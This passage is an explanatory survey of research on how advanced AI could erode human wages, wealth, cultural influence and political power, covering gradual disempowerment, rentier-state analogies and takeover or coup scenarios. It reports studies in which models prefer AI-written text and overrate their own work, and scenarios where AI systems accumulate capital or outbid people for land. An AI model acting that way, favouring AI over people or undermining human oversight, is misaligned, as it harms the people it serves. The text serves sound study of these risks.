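In this economy, machines alone can produce any amount, but they also make people somewhat more productive. As *AK* grows, wages keep rising while labour's share of income keeps falling. With one worker and *B* equal to 1, raising *AK* from 100 to 10,000 raises the wage from 11 to 101 and reduces labour's share from 9% to 1%.

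If machines are exact replacements for people, so that *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, the wage stays at *B* however many machines there are. Trammell argues that theory cannot determine whether *B* is high or low. Korinek and Suh calculated that wages would settle at a low level, but Trammell objects that this result depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice. Their warning that wages could collapse therefore deserves more trust than their estimate of how far wages would fall.

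Wages reliably fall if machines are close substitutes for people and a fixed supply of land or some other resource makes each extra worker less productive. They can also fall without scarce land, if machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use. Investors then move their money out of those tools, leaving workers with little equipment. In a reply, Barnett agreed on these conditions and called the ones that lead to very low wages fairly plausible.

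In Restrepo's model, wages could be higher than today's and still become a trivial share of the economy. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, an hour of a nurse's work is worth as much as the computing power needed to do the same work. As a group, workers earn at least as much as before. To explain why, Restrepo imagines moving a few workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they added to the AI economy, a competitive market would already have moved them. But the zone would need land and energy, and the argument fails if the AI economy can outbid the zone for these resources. Restrepo expects AI to limit this problem by expanding the supply of land and energy.

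Labour's share of income still falls toward zero in this model. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. That day is remote, though, since on Restrepo's estimate for current computers, 10²¹, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times just to match all human brains. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call the paper's predictions striking and say they describe a world with both AGI and abundant computing. Without abundant computing, people could remain essential for decades after AI had learned to do their work.

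Models of the next few years show much smaller effects. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes output 32% higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster and workers move toward those jobs. Wages in 2030 might therefore show little sign of the collapse that the long-run models allow.

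### Work that people want from a person

All these models assume that buyers care only about the result, but buyers often also care who produced it. Chess players have been weaker than computers since the 1990s, and people still watch them. Few people would send a robot to give the speech at a friend's wedding, even if it spoke better. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the first candidate for what would stay scarce is the "relational sector", work whose value depends partly on the relationship between the people involved.

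The economic case for work that only people can do is quite strong. As machine-made goods become cheap, people can spend a larger part of their income on whatever is still scarce. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is one reason live music has become expensive compared with recorded music. If only people could provide certain important services, AI might raise labour's share of income instead of destroying it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept this logic but doubt that it will apply for long. They argue that it would fail even if machines did not take over every job, as long as each human service had a machine-made alternative that customers found fairly close, because spending would then not shift sharply to the human version.

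Restrepo asks how much people would pay to have a person provide a service. Suppose an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired, or an AI doctor was much better at treating sick children. Few parents would refuse the treatment just because a person had not provided it. This is convincing for medicine, where the patient mostly wants to get well, but less so for sport or friendship, where replacing the person changes what the customer is buying. Restrepo's limit on wages assumes that enough computing power can make up for anything a machine lacks, which might not be true for services like these.

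Some work might also stay human by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing. But Korinek and Suh see two pressures against reserving them. If AI judges were clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving people's cases to human error would become hard to defend. And robots might become so lifelike that a congregation could not tell whether its priest was human.

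Keeping work human on a large scale would also be expensive. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. It waits about 14 years before holding machines back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Countries that did not slow down would soon be far richer, and perhaps much stronger militarily.

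A few jobs protected by law would cost much less and might give people more influence than a large number of jobs for waiters and musicians, because a judge can rule against a company and a director can refuse to sign. If the law required a human signature on every merger, even AI systems with no interest in people would have to pay for one. But that income would last only as long as the law did, and the AI systems would prefer to hire directors who signed anything. Most people would also never hold one of these jobs.

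### Who would pay for human work

If only people want human services, the money they spend on them circulates among people and brings in nothing from AI systems. Suppose the people of a town receive 1,000 a year from their investments and spend 40% of all their income on one another's services. They earn 667 in wages, for a total income of 1,667, and spend the other 1,000 on goods that AI systems make. If their investment income falls to 100, their wages fall to 67. They might be just as good at teaching and cooking as before, and value one another's company just as much, but they can only buy from outside what their investments pay for. Their jobs would give them purpose and some income, but no bargaining power over AI systems.

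AI systems might be customers too. Those that served human owners would buy what the owners wanted, and those that tried to please people might pay to find out what people liked. Training on human writing could also give some of them a taste for human art. These are reasons to expect some demand, but each depends on the AI systems' aims. An AI system indifferent to people would not pay more for something because a person had made it. *AI and the Human Condition*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, describes a large potential upside for people who make content but says that this might be "wishful thinking".

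Even steady demand for human services would not make people necessary. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's remark that sports and restaurants would hardly delay the building of a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of a star's light. If every chef and footballer went on strike, many people would miss their services, but AI companies could carry on. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by Anton Korinek, describes an economy that could run without people, "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

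### Living on capital

People who could not live on their wages might live on what they own, as Barnett and colleagues expect. Trammell and Patel agree that income would shift to capital, and ask who would receive that income. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools add little without more workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. They expect this to stop once robots can use the tools. Capital would then stay productive however much of it there was, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

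Most people own very little that would be valuable in an AI economy. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth after subtracting their debts. Those in the poorer half who do own something often own a house, which is of little use to an AI economy. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from an ageing building or a location near other people, rather than the land itself. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring in machines that make cheap labour more productive.

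Returns would also differ between investors. Trammell and Patel expect AI to give everyone with the same budget equally good investment advice, but some of the fastest-growing companies are private and take money only from large investors. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Over time, the people who started richest and saved most would own almost everything. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital, which would have to be global because capital could move easily. An investor who stops adding to a factory in a high-tax country and builds elsewhere needs over a decade to shift most of the investment if returns are 5% a year, but only about a year if they are 100%.

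The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers the prediction that capital will take all income too extreme. For that to happen while people can still do useful work, returns on capital would have to stay high enough to reward saving no matter how much capital people built. Scarce land or energy could prevent this, and so could progress in AI, because each new generation makes older computers less valuable. If computers lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 5% return, the computers must earn 35% a year to attract investment. With such limits on returns, capital's share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there. Workers would still matter in that case, and a tax on capital would hurt them by leaving them with fewer machines to work with.

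Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. But the evidence that machines and people are poor substitutes is less reassuring, because it comes from machines that needed people to run them. Who owns the capital might also matter more for human influence than whether its share is 70% or 100%, and several critics of Trammell and Patel think people would not own it.

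Zvi observes that Trammell and Patel's essay is mainly about how people will divide the wealth and mostly takes for granted that they will have it. If AI systems can own property, those that invest for themselves could earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital, without taking anything from anyone. If they cannot own property, Zvi thinks they would struggle to do business at all. This last claim seems hasty, since an AI system could trade on its owner's behalf, as an employee does now. In a comment below the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* cites *Capital Ownership* and expects the human share to fall to roughly zero, since AI systems would be the first to understand the value of new kinds of capital.

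### How small differences in returns add up

Suppose that people and AI systems both reinvest everything they earn, and that human portfolios grow more slowly. If the difference is *g* a year, the ratio of human to AI wealth after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e⁻ᵍᵗ

If AI systems' wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than people's, the ratio of human to AI wealth halves about every 35 years, and if it grows 10 points faster, the ratio halves about every seven. If people started with 90% of all wealth, AI systems would catch up in about 110 years in the first case and 22 in the second.

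If people earned 5% a year on their wealth and AI systems earned 7%, human wealth would still grow about 5.5-fold in the first 35 years, so a person who looked only at her own account would not see that the human share of total wealth was shrinking.

People would also have to spend some of their wealth to live. If they spent 3% of it each year while AI systems spent nothing, a 2-point difference in returns would become a 5-point difference in growth, and the ratio of human to AI wealth would halve every 14 years. AI systems with their own aims would spend too, perhaps a great deal, but much of that might go to more computers and better software, which would add to their wealth.

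The difference could also be close to zero. People could hire AI systems to invest for them, and if these were as good as the ones investing for themselves and passed on all the gains, the two kinds of portfolio would grow at the same rate. But investors today cannot easily tell whether a fund manager has kept the best opportunities for someone else, and this would be harder with AI managers whose reasoning they could not follow. A 2% annual fee, no higher than some hedge funds charge today, would also be enough to produce the 35-year halving.

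### If people had nothing left to sell

Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort because the AI economy would be so rich. But once people had no economic or military power, such payments would be charity, whether from governments or private owners. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some leverage because they could still do damage, such as by engineering a virus. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answers that viruses endanger people much more than data centres. A government that took the threat seriously would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to control them more closely.

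Some people argue that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone, since the solar system is so big that they would give up little by doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in a 2024 post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would barely notice the loss, but he still would not give the money to a stranger who asked for it. Yudkowsky does not expect people to get the sunlight through trade either.

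The post makes a good case that giving up a small fraction of a resource is still a loss. Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight, several thousand times what humanity uses, and an AI system that wanted energy could find a use for it. But the comparison with Arnault is not quite fair. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth who might ask would cost him over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas sparing Earth would mean granting a single request, at least unless AI systems had many other good causes to consider.

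The argument also depends on AI systems not caring about people at all. In the discussion below the post, one reader agreed with Yudkowsky's statement provided that condition held. An AI system that cared very slightly might behave quite differently. If it devoted one billionth of its income to what people wanted, it could pay for Earth's sunlight twice over. The low price therefore matters after all, but AI systems might not care even that much, or might care about something other than people living as they wish.

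People who still owned part of the AI economy could buy the sunlight that reaches Earth. Suppose they start with 90% of all wealth and spend nothing else, and the sunlight's price, as a share of all wealth, equals Earth's share of the Sun's output. If their investments grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly than those of AI systems, they could afford it for about 240 years. If the gap were 2 points, they could afford it for almost 1,200 years. They would lose most of their influence over the economy long before they became unable to afford the sunlight. This all assumes that AI systems would keep respecting their property and agree to sell.

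## The view that shared language and culture would keep AI close to people

To buy sunlight or anything else from AI systems, people would have to tell them what they wanted and what they could offer. People can already do this because AI systems use human languages. Some writers think this is crucial to whether the two sides could deal with each other. Others think AI systems inherit much more than language from people, and would carry on human culture even if people no longer did most of the work.

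### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, describes work that ants could do for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, checking walls for leaks, digging tunnels and chasing other insects off crops. Humans cannot get this work by force, because attacking a colony yields only dead ants, dirt and a few crumbs.

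Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms a day, and that much sugar costs around $3, so Grace guesses that $5 a day would attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip perhaps 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants might therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for human cleaners.

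Grace argues that people do not make such deals with ants because they cannot explain them. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. But even a very simple message would benefit both sides, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if the ants left the kitchen. AI systems can talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle. People would not need to understand an AI system's most advanced ideas to make simple deals with it, though they might need to understand much more to know whether a deal was fair.

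Grace accepts that the ants have one advantage in this comparison, because they can do things that people cannot, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. But AI systems could become very powerful well before then, and people might keep various niche jobs in the meantime.

### What a shared language leaves out

Some readers replied that ants lack much more than language. An ant colony that understood an order to clean the floor would still have to plan the work, notice when it was finished and cope if someone had moved the bin. One reader listed four conditions for trade with ants: people could communicate with them easily, the ants kept their bargains, they did some useful tasks reliably, and no machine or specially bred ant could do the work with fewer resources. People can probably meet the first three conditions when dealing with AI systems. The reader expected people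 to fail the fourth, which is the same problem that arises with human wages.

Unreliable workers also become more of a problem as human work loses value. Suppose an AI system hires 1,000 people. Of these, 990 save it $10 each, and the other ten sabotage the work, doing $1,500 of damage each. The system gains $9,900 and loses $15,000. If each honest worker had saved it $100, it would have come out far ahead. The cost of guarding against a few angry people need not fall just because everyone's work is worth less.

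A more serious objection is that the strong often talk to the weak without trading with them. Dogs understand commands and rewards, yet people own them and have bred them for obedience over thousands of years. Enslaved people often spoke their owners' language well and did valuable work, but the owners did not have to bargain with them because the law and armed men were on the owners' side.

A shared language also makes threats as easy as offers of payment. Grace's own example of a useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is closer to an order than a deal. One reader imagined ants who knew that killing them would cost $20 and offered to leave for $1. Another answered that people would treat this as extortion, since the ants had no right to be in the house. Grace makes a good case that a very weak party can still be useful, but whether it gets paid depends on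 whether it can refuse, and a shared language alone does not make it able to.

### AI systems that learn from human writing

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of mostly human writing. To do this well, it has to learn a lot about human jokes, arguments, laws and moral judgments. Current models usually condemn cruelty in terms most people would recognise, and can explain why.

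Developers also use plain language to shape a model's behaviour. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the developer then trains it on the new versions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that is much longer than a list of principles and in which the company explains its reasons, mainly to Claude. Anthropic writes there that Claude need not feel like an outsider to human civilisation, and asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI.

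Shared language and culture give people a way to influence AI systems that ants do not have with people. A philosopher who finds a bad argument in Anthropic's constitution for its models can criticise it in public, and Anthropic can revise the text and train the next model on the new version. A novel or a court judgment may also have a small effect, because future models may learn from it. People can have this kind of influence even if AI is better than them at every job.

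However, a model can know about a value without acting on it, just as a historian can explain why the Aztecs practised human sacrifice without wanting to take part. Training on human writing teaches a model to describe human values, but developers have to train it further to follow them, and their methods are imperfect. Human writing also contains plenty of conquest and fraud. Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's constitution, so most people have about as much influence over the document as they have over the company. Claude models also helped to draft it, so some of what each model learns about human values comes from earlier models.

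### AI systems as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that human evolution had come to depend more on culture than on genes, and that machines would soon be able to carry culture forward without human bodies. He regarded these machines as humanity's children. Robin Hanson has similarly argued that modern AI systems come out of human culture and that companies select them to fill roles people designed for one another. He adds that biological descendants would change too. Someone from 1500 would find much of today's morality shocking, and people today might be just as shocked by their distant descendants.

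This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants present values to last forever, but it offers much less to people who want a say in what happens. Moravec expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, then fade away as the machines sought their own fortunes. Italian descends from Latin, and Italian law owes a lot to Roman law, but the ancient Romans have no say in how Italy is governed today. Ancestors influence where their descendants start but cannot object to what those descendants do later, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the ability to object as essential.

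Parents also usually hand over control to their children late in life, and the children remember being cared for. People living through a transition to AI might have decades left to live, and they would need land and energy that AI systems could also use.

A culture can even thrive while the people who made it have little power. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, and in some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever. Yet these cultures are marginal within the modern states that surround them. Human culture could be similarly marginal in a world run by AI systems, with more music and better films than today but little effect on where society goes.

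### The human filter on culture

The main objection to relying on culture is that AI could change how culture evolves. Until now, a recipe, a religion or a law has lasted only if people learned it and passed it on. Ideas that helped people tended to spread because the communities that held them did well, while severely harmful ones tended to run out of followers or leave their communities worse off than rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people kept culture roughly in line with human interests, though nobody designed it to do so.

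When a diet makes people faint today, they warn their friends and it goes out of fashion. Now suppose AI systems write most articles about food, other AI systems decide which ones to recommend, and still others summarise them to write new ones. The diet can't make any of these systems ill. If it is easy to explain and fits well with other articles, it can keep spreading to new people after everyone who tried it has given up. AI systems could also produce and test new versions of the diet much faster than people could learn to distrust those versions.

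People have never been very good at filtering out harmful ideas. Smoking spread around the world because most of its victims die decades after they start, by which time they have passed the habit on. AI systems might filter some ideas better than people do. A model with sound medical knowledge, for example, could reject a harmful diet before anyone tried it. Losing the human filter is therefore dangerous only if AI systems select ideas with less regard for human welfare than people do. But even if they select well, people will be relying on the AI systems' judgment and will have less influence.

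*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops this objection and describes three ways in which AI could displace people. AI systems could make most stories, images and music, and they could choose what people see. They could also replace other people as the companions, tutors and therapists with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the third the most profound, and argues that losing culture is more dangerous than losing jobs or political power because people may not notice. People know that something is wrong when they cannot find work, but they may see nothing to resist if culture has changed what they want.

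This could well happen, but it is hard to test, because someone who enjoys AI-made culture might have lost the ability to object to it or might simply like it. People also sometimes notice how culture affects them. Many complain about social media while using it every day.

The best-known example of culture passing between AI systems is evidence that models can preserve a piece of culture, but it does not show that they can spread one without human interest. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could later make even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, act like Sydney. Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, rather than people, spread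 the character. But people had already filtered what entered that loop, because they published the conversations they found fascinating.

### Evidence that AI systems prefer AI writing

If AI systems had the same tastes as people, it would matter less whether a person or an AI chose what to read. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description written by a person and another by a language model. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Human research assistants did the same task without knowing which descriptions were written by AI. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

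| Item | Author of the AI text | Choices by models | Choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The study used human judges to check whether the AI descriptions were simply better. People usually preferred the human descriptions of products, so the AI ones apparently were not better there. For papers and films the difference is smaller, and in one case it disappears. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. The models are also several generations old.

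The product figures give a sense of how quickly a market could turn. Suppose the other 64% of human choices went to the human-written description, and AI assistants make a share *s* of all purchases. The AI-written description then wins more than half the sales when

0.36 + 0.53*s* > 0.5

This is true once *s* exceeds about 26%. Sellers would then do better with AI-written descriptions, even though most buyers were still human and preferred human-written ones. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people would have to pay for AI writing help or face discrimination. If AI agents later came to do much of the buying and selling, the same bias could gradually push people out of the economy.

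*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the same experiments to test whether models favour AI writing in general or only their own. After allowing for differences in how appealing each model's writing was and how much each chooser favoured AI text, Żatuchin found that models preferred their own writing by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

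If each AI model favoured only its own writing, human writers would be one group of outsiders among many. A shared taste is worse for people because it gives AI writing an advantage with every model. This makes it somewhat easier to imagine AI systems treating one another as insiders and people as outsiders, although liking the same prose is far from agreeing to act together.

Models may favor AI-written text simply because it is familiar to them. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever had written it. In other work, rewriting two answers in the same style reduced a model's preference for its own by a third to a half. If familiarity explains most of the effect, people could avoid lower scores by writing as models do, but they would then be adapting their culture to AI.

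The preference also appears in fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without being told who wrote them. The model gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and for overall creativity, including stories by other models. Its ratings differed sharply from those of the human judges.

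Newer models make a similar mistake in professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is harder to excuse as a difference in taste, because the human work was better. But people overrate their own work too, and comparing a model's work only with a person's doesn't show whether the model would also have favoured another AI system's work.

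### Changes in human writing and speech

People will not necessarily protect human writing either. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators working across nine languages told human from AI text 87.6% of the time. The AI text was less concrete, less varied, and missed cultural nuances. Yet the annotators did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they could not tell which text was human. Explaining the differences to the models partly closed the gap in over half the cases, so some of these weaknesses may be temporary.

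AI also seems to be changing how people talk. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcast episodes and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. This is a small change, and using these words doesn't reduce anyone's influence. People have always picked up words from what they read and hear.

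A loss of variety would matter more, because people can choose only among the ideas they come across. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Using AI helped individual writers, so they had little reason to stop for the sake of the group's variety.

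To protect human culture, Sahoo proposes an index that governments would use to track AI's role in it. The index would combine the share of popular works that people make, the share of recommendations they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how varied AI-made culture is. Citizens chosen by lot would set binding rules, and companies would need approval before releasing new kinds of cultural AI. This system would give people a formal say before their preferences had changed. It would also give public bodies a great deal of power over speech, because they could decide in advance which kinds of stories, companions and tutors people may have.

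The index could also count human labour as human influence. If villagers asked AI to write all their songs and rejected the ones they disliked, the village would score badly on production even though its people decided what to sing. A country whose novelists wrote only what AI reviewers rewarded could score well, because people would still be writing the books.

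## The view that influence fades once people are no longer needed

Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, culture and the state to stop depending on people. They published the argument in January 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their say over where society is heading even if no AI system wanted power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

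Economies and governments give people much, but far from all, of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this mainly to the implicit influence people have because institutions need them. Even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on human labour, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If machines did the work better, institutions could neglect people and still function. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026).

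### How competition removes people from the economy

A bank that has a loan officer approve every loan must pay her and wait for her answer. If AI systems learned to judge loans faster and more accurately, a rival that let them decide alone could lend more cheaply and take the bank's customers. The bank's managers might value her work and still have to let her go. A company can also copy a trained AI system for little more than the cost of the computers, whereas each new loan officer needs years of training. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey rules on wages and safety, few of which apply to AI.

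Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop preparing for a job before AI can do it. A student deciding whether to spend ten years becoming a radiologist has to guess what software will be able to do by then. If enough students choose something else, hospitals will run short of radiologists and buy the software even if it is worse than expected.

Duvenaud thinks people will be replaced for moral reasons as well as economic ones. Comparative advantage might still leave people with some wage, but employers would have to find, supervise and correct them. Similarly, few employers would want a 12-year-old who offered to work for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that once machines operate more safely than surgeons, letting a person operate would look like letting a child operate while visiting a parent's workplace. The moral argument is more worrying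 than the economic one, because even people who cared a great deal about human influence would choose the machine when their own child needed surgery.

The surgery example applies less well to people whose job is to choose goals. A hospital's board decides whom the hospital should serve, and greater skill does not settle that question. But the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem describes how boards could lose this power too. In its scenario, a board overrules its AI system, the share price plummets because the system had the better strategy, and other boards learn not to overrule theirs.

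Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while AI systems make more of the decisions and use more of the output. Growth figures would look excellent and would not reveal this shift. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, either because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because suppliers stop maintaining infrastructure for such a small group of customers.

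Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period of cheap goods and better services first, until the machine economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource runs short. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", since the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. He points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

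The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that AI systems could expand into space and leave people part of the Earth while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. He compared people to a monkey living in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows plot by plot, whoever lives at its edge has a strong reason to take the next piece. This is a good answer to the claim that people would be safe because AI systems would lose so little by leaving them land. It also means that the danger depends on AI systems and their owners remaining divided, the same condition that *The case for AI property rights* needs for its argument in favor of property rights.

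### How a state could stop depending on its citizens

Governments would have their own reasons to replace people. AI officials could work all night and apply rules consistently, and they would not take bribes or build rival centres of power. A country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the results could look good for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

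Elections could continue even as people lost influence. Ministers would still sign laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. An oversight board might need more AI to understand the AI it was overseeing. Citizens could still protest, but a government with good enough surveillance could stop most protests before they began, and its automated police would not refuse orders.

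Such a state would also be easier to seize. If a man goes on the radio today and declares himself president, Duvenaud says, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. With an army of robots, only the few people with administrator access would know who was in charge. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually for some time and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or an AI takeover. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, a personal estimate that covers sudden disasters as well as gradual ones.

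Duvenaud also argues that citizens would become a burden. People without jobs would live on payments from the state, and the main way to increase those payments would be to campaign. If the total were fixed, one group could gain only at another's expense, so people would have less reason to want their neighbours educated, organised or free to speak. Governments can tolerate roadblocks while most protesters have to be at work on Monday, but perhaps not when 30–40% of the population has no job to return to.

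Wiblin noticed a tension, since people would be losing political power while having more time and better tools for making trouble. Duvenaud answered that governments would take away people's freedoms because people had become so disruptive. But a government can respond to unrest with concessions as well as force. Duvenaud also concedes that campaigners could persuade the state to increase the total for everyone, so they would not be fighting over a fixed sum.

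### How one loss speeds up the other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy and the state can do harm, although people usually expect each to correct the other. Governments can regulate companies that mistreat people, and voters and businesses can resist a government that goes wrong. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes.

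A basic income would protect people who had lost their wages, but it would also make them dependent on the government. Because the government would no longer need them, it would have less reason to act in their interests. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

Suppose a country raises 100 a year in tax, 80 of it from workers' wages and spending and 20 from company profits. AI then takes over most work, and revenue doubles to 200, with 30 coming from workers and 170 from AI companies. The country can easily afford a basic income. But a general strike, which used to put 80% of revenue at risk, now puts only 15% at risk. A single AI company that pays 50 can threaten to move abroad, which would cost the country a quarter of its revenue.

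This company asks the government to drop a rule that a person must approve every loan and dismissal. The unions object, but ministers have pensions and hospitals to pay for, so they give way without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a law. More people lose their jobs, the workers' contribution falls to 10, and the company's next request is harder to refuse.

A simple model shows when this would feed on itself. Let *a* be the share of revenue that comes from AI profits, and suppose that the share from workers grows each year at the rate

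*v* − *ka*

Here *k* measures how well AI companies turn their importance to the treasury into favourable rules, and *v* measures how strongly voters can push back without relying on the taxes they pay. With made-up values of 0.2 for *k* and 0.06 for *v*, the two forces balance when AI supplies 30% of revenue. The workers' share recovers by 1% a year when AI supplies 25%, but shrinks by 1% a year at 35% and by 6% a year at 60%. The same voters might therefore succeed early but fail once AI supplies more of the revenue.

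Much of the disagreement is about *v*. If votes remain as effective whatever happens to the economy, people can keep their influence or even regain some. Kulveit and colleagues expect *v* to fall as well, because votes are effective only while officials and soldiers act on them. If *v* fell to 0.03, people would start losing influence once AI supplied 15% of revenue.

### States that live on oil

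In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base a similar argument on countries that sell oil or minerals. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten those in power. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource, has less reason to build schools, since educated citizens would add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to have less reason to invest in people too. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody powerful would gain by paying for them.

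Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies about as heavily as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

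They also give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so a ruler who thinks ahead has some reason to develop other industries. And AI could replace even the officials and soldiers whom oil states still need.

Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in too many other ways. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian. Many of their results suggested a benefit.

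*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect had changed. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918. For decades after that, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, until those countries' governments seized control of the profits in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above the $100 line became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as countries below it. After 1980, countries below the line became democratic more than twice as often as those above it, and about five times as often if the line is set at $500.

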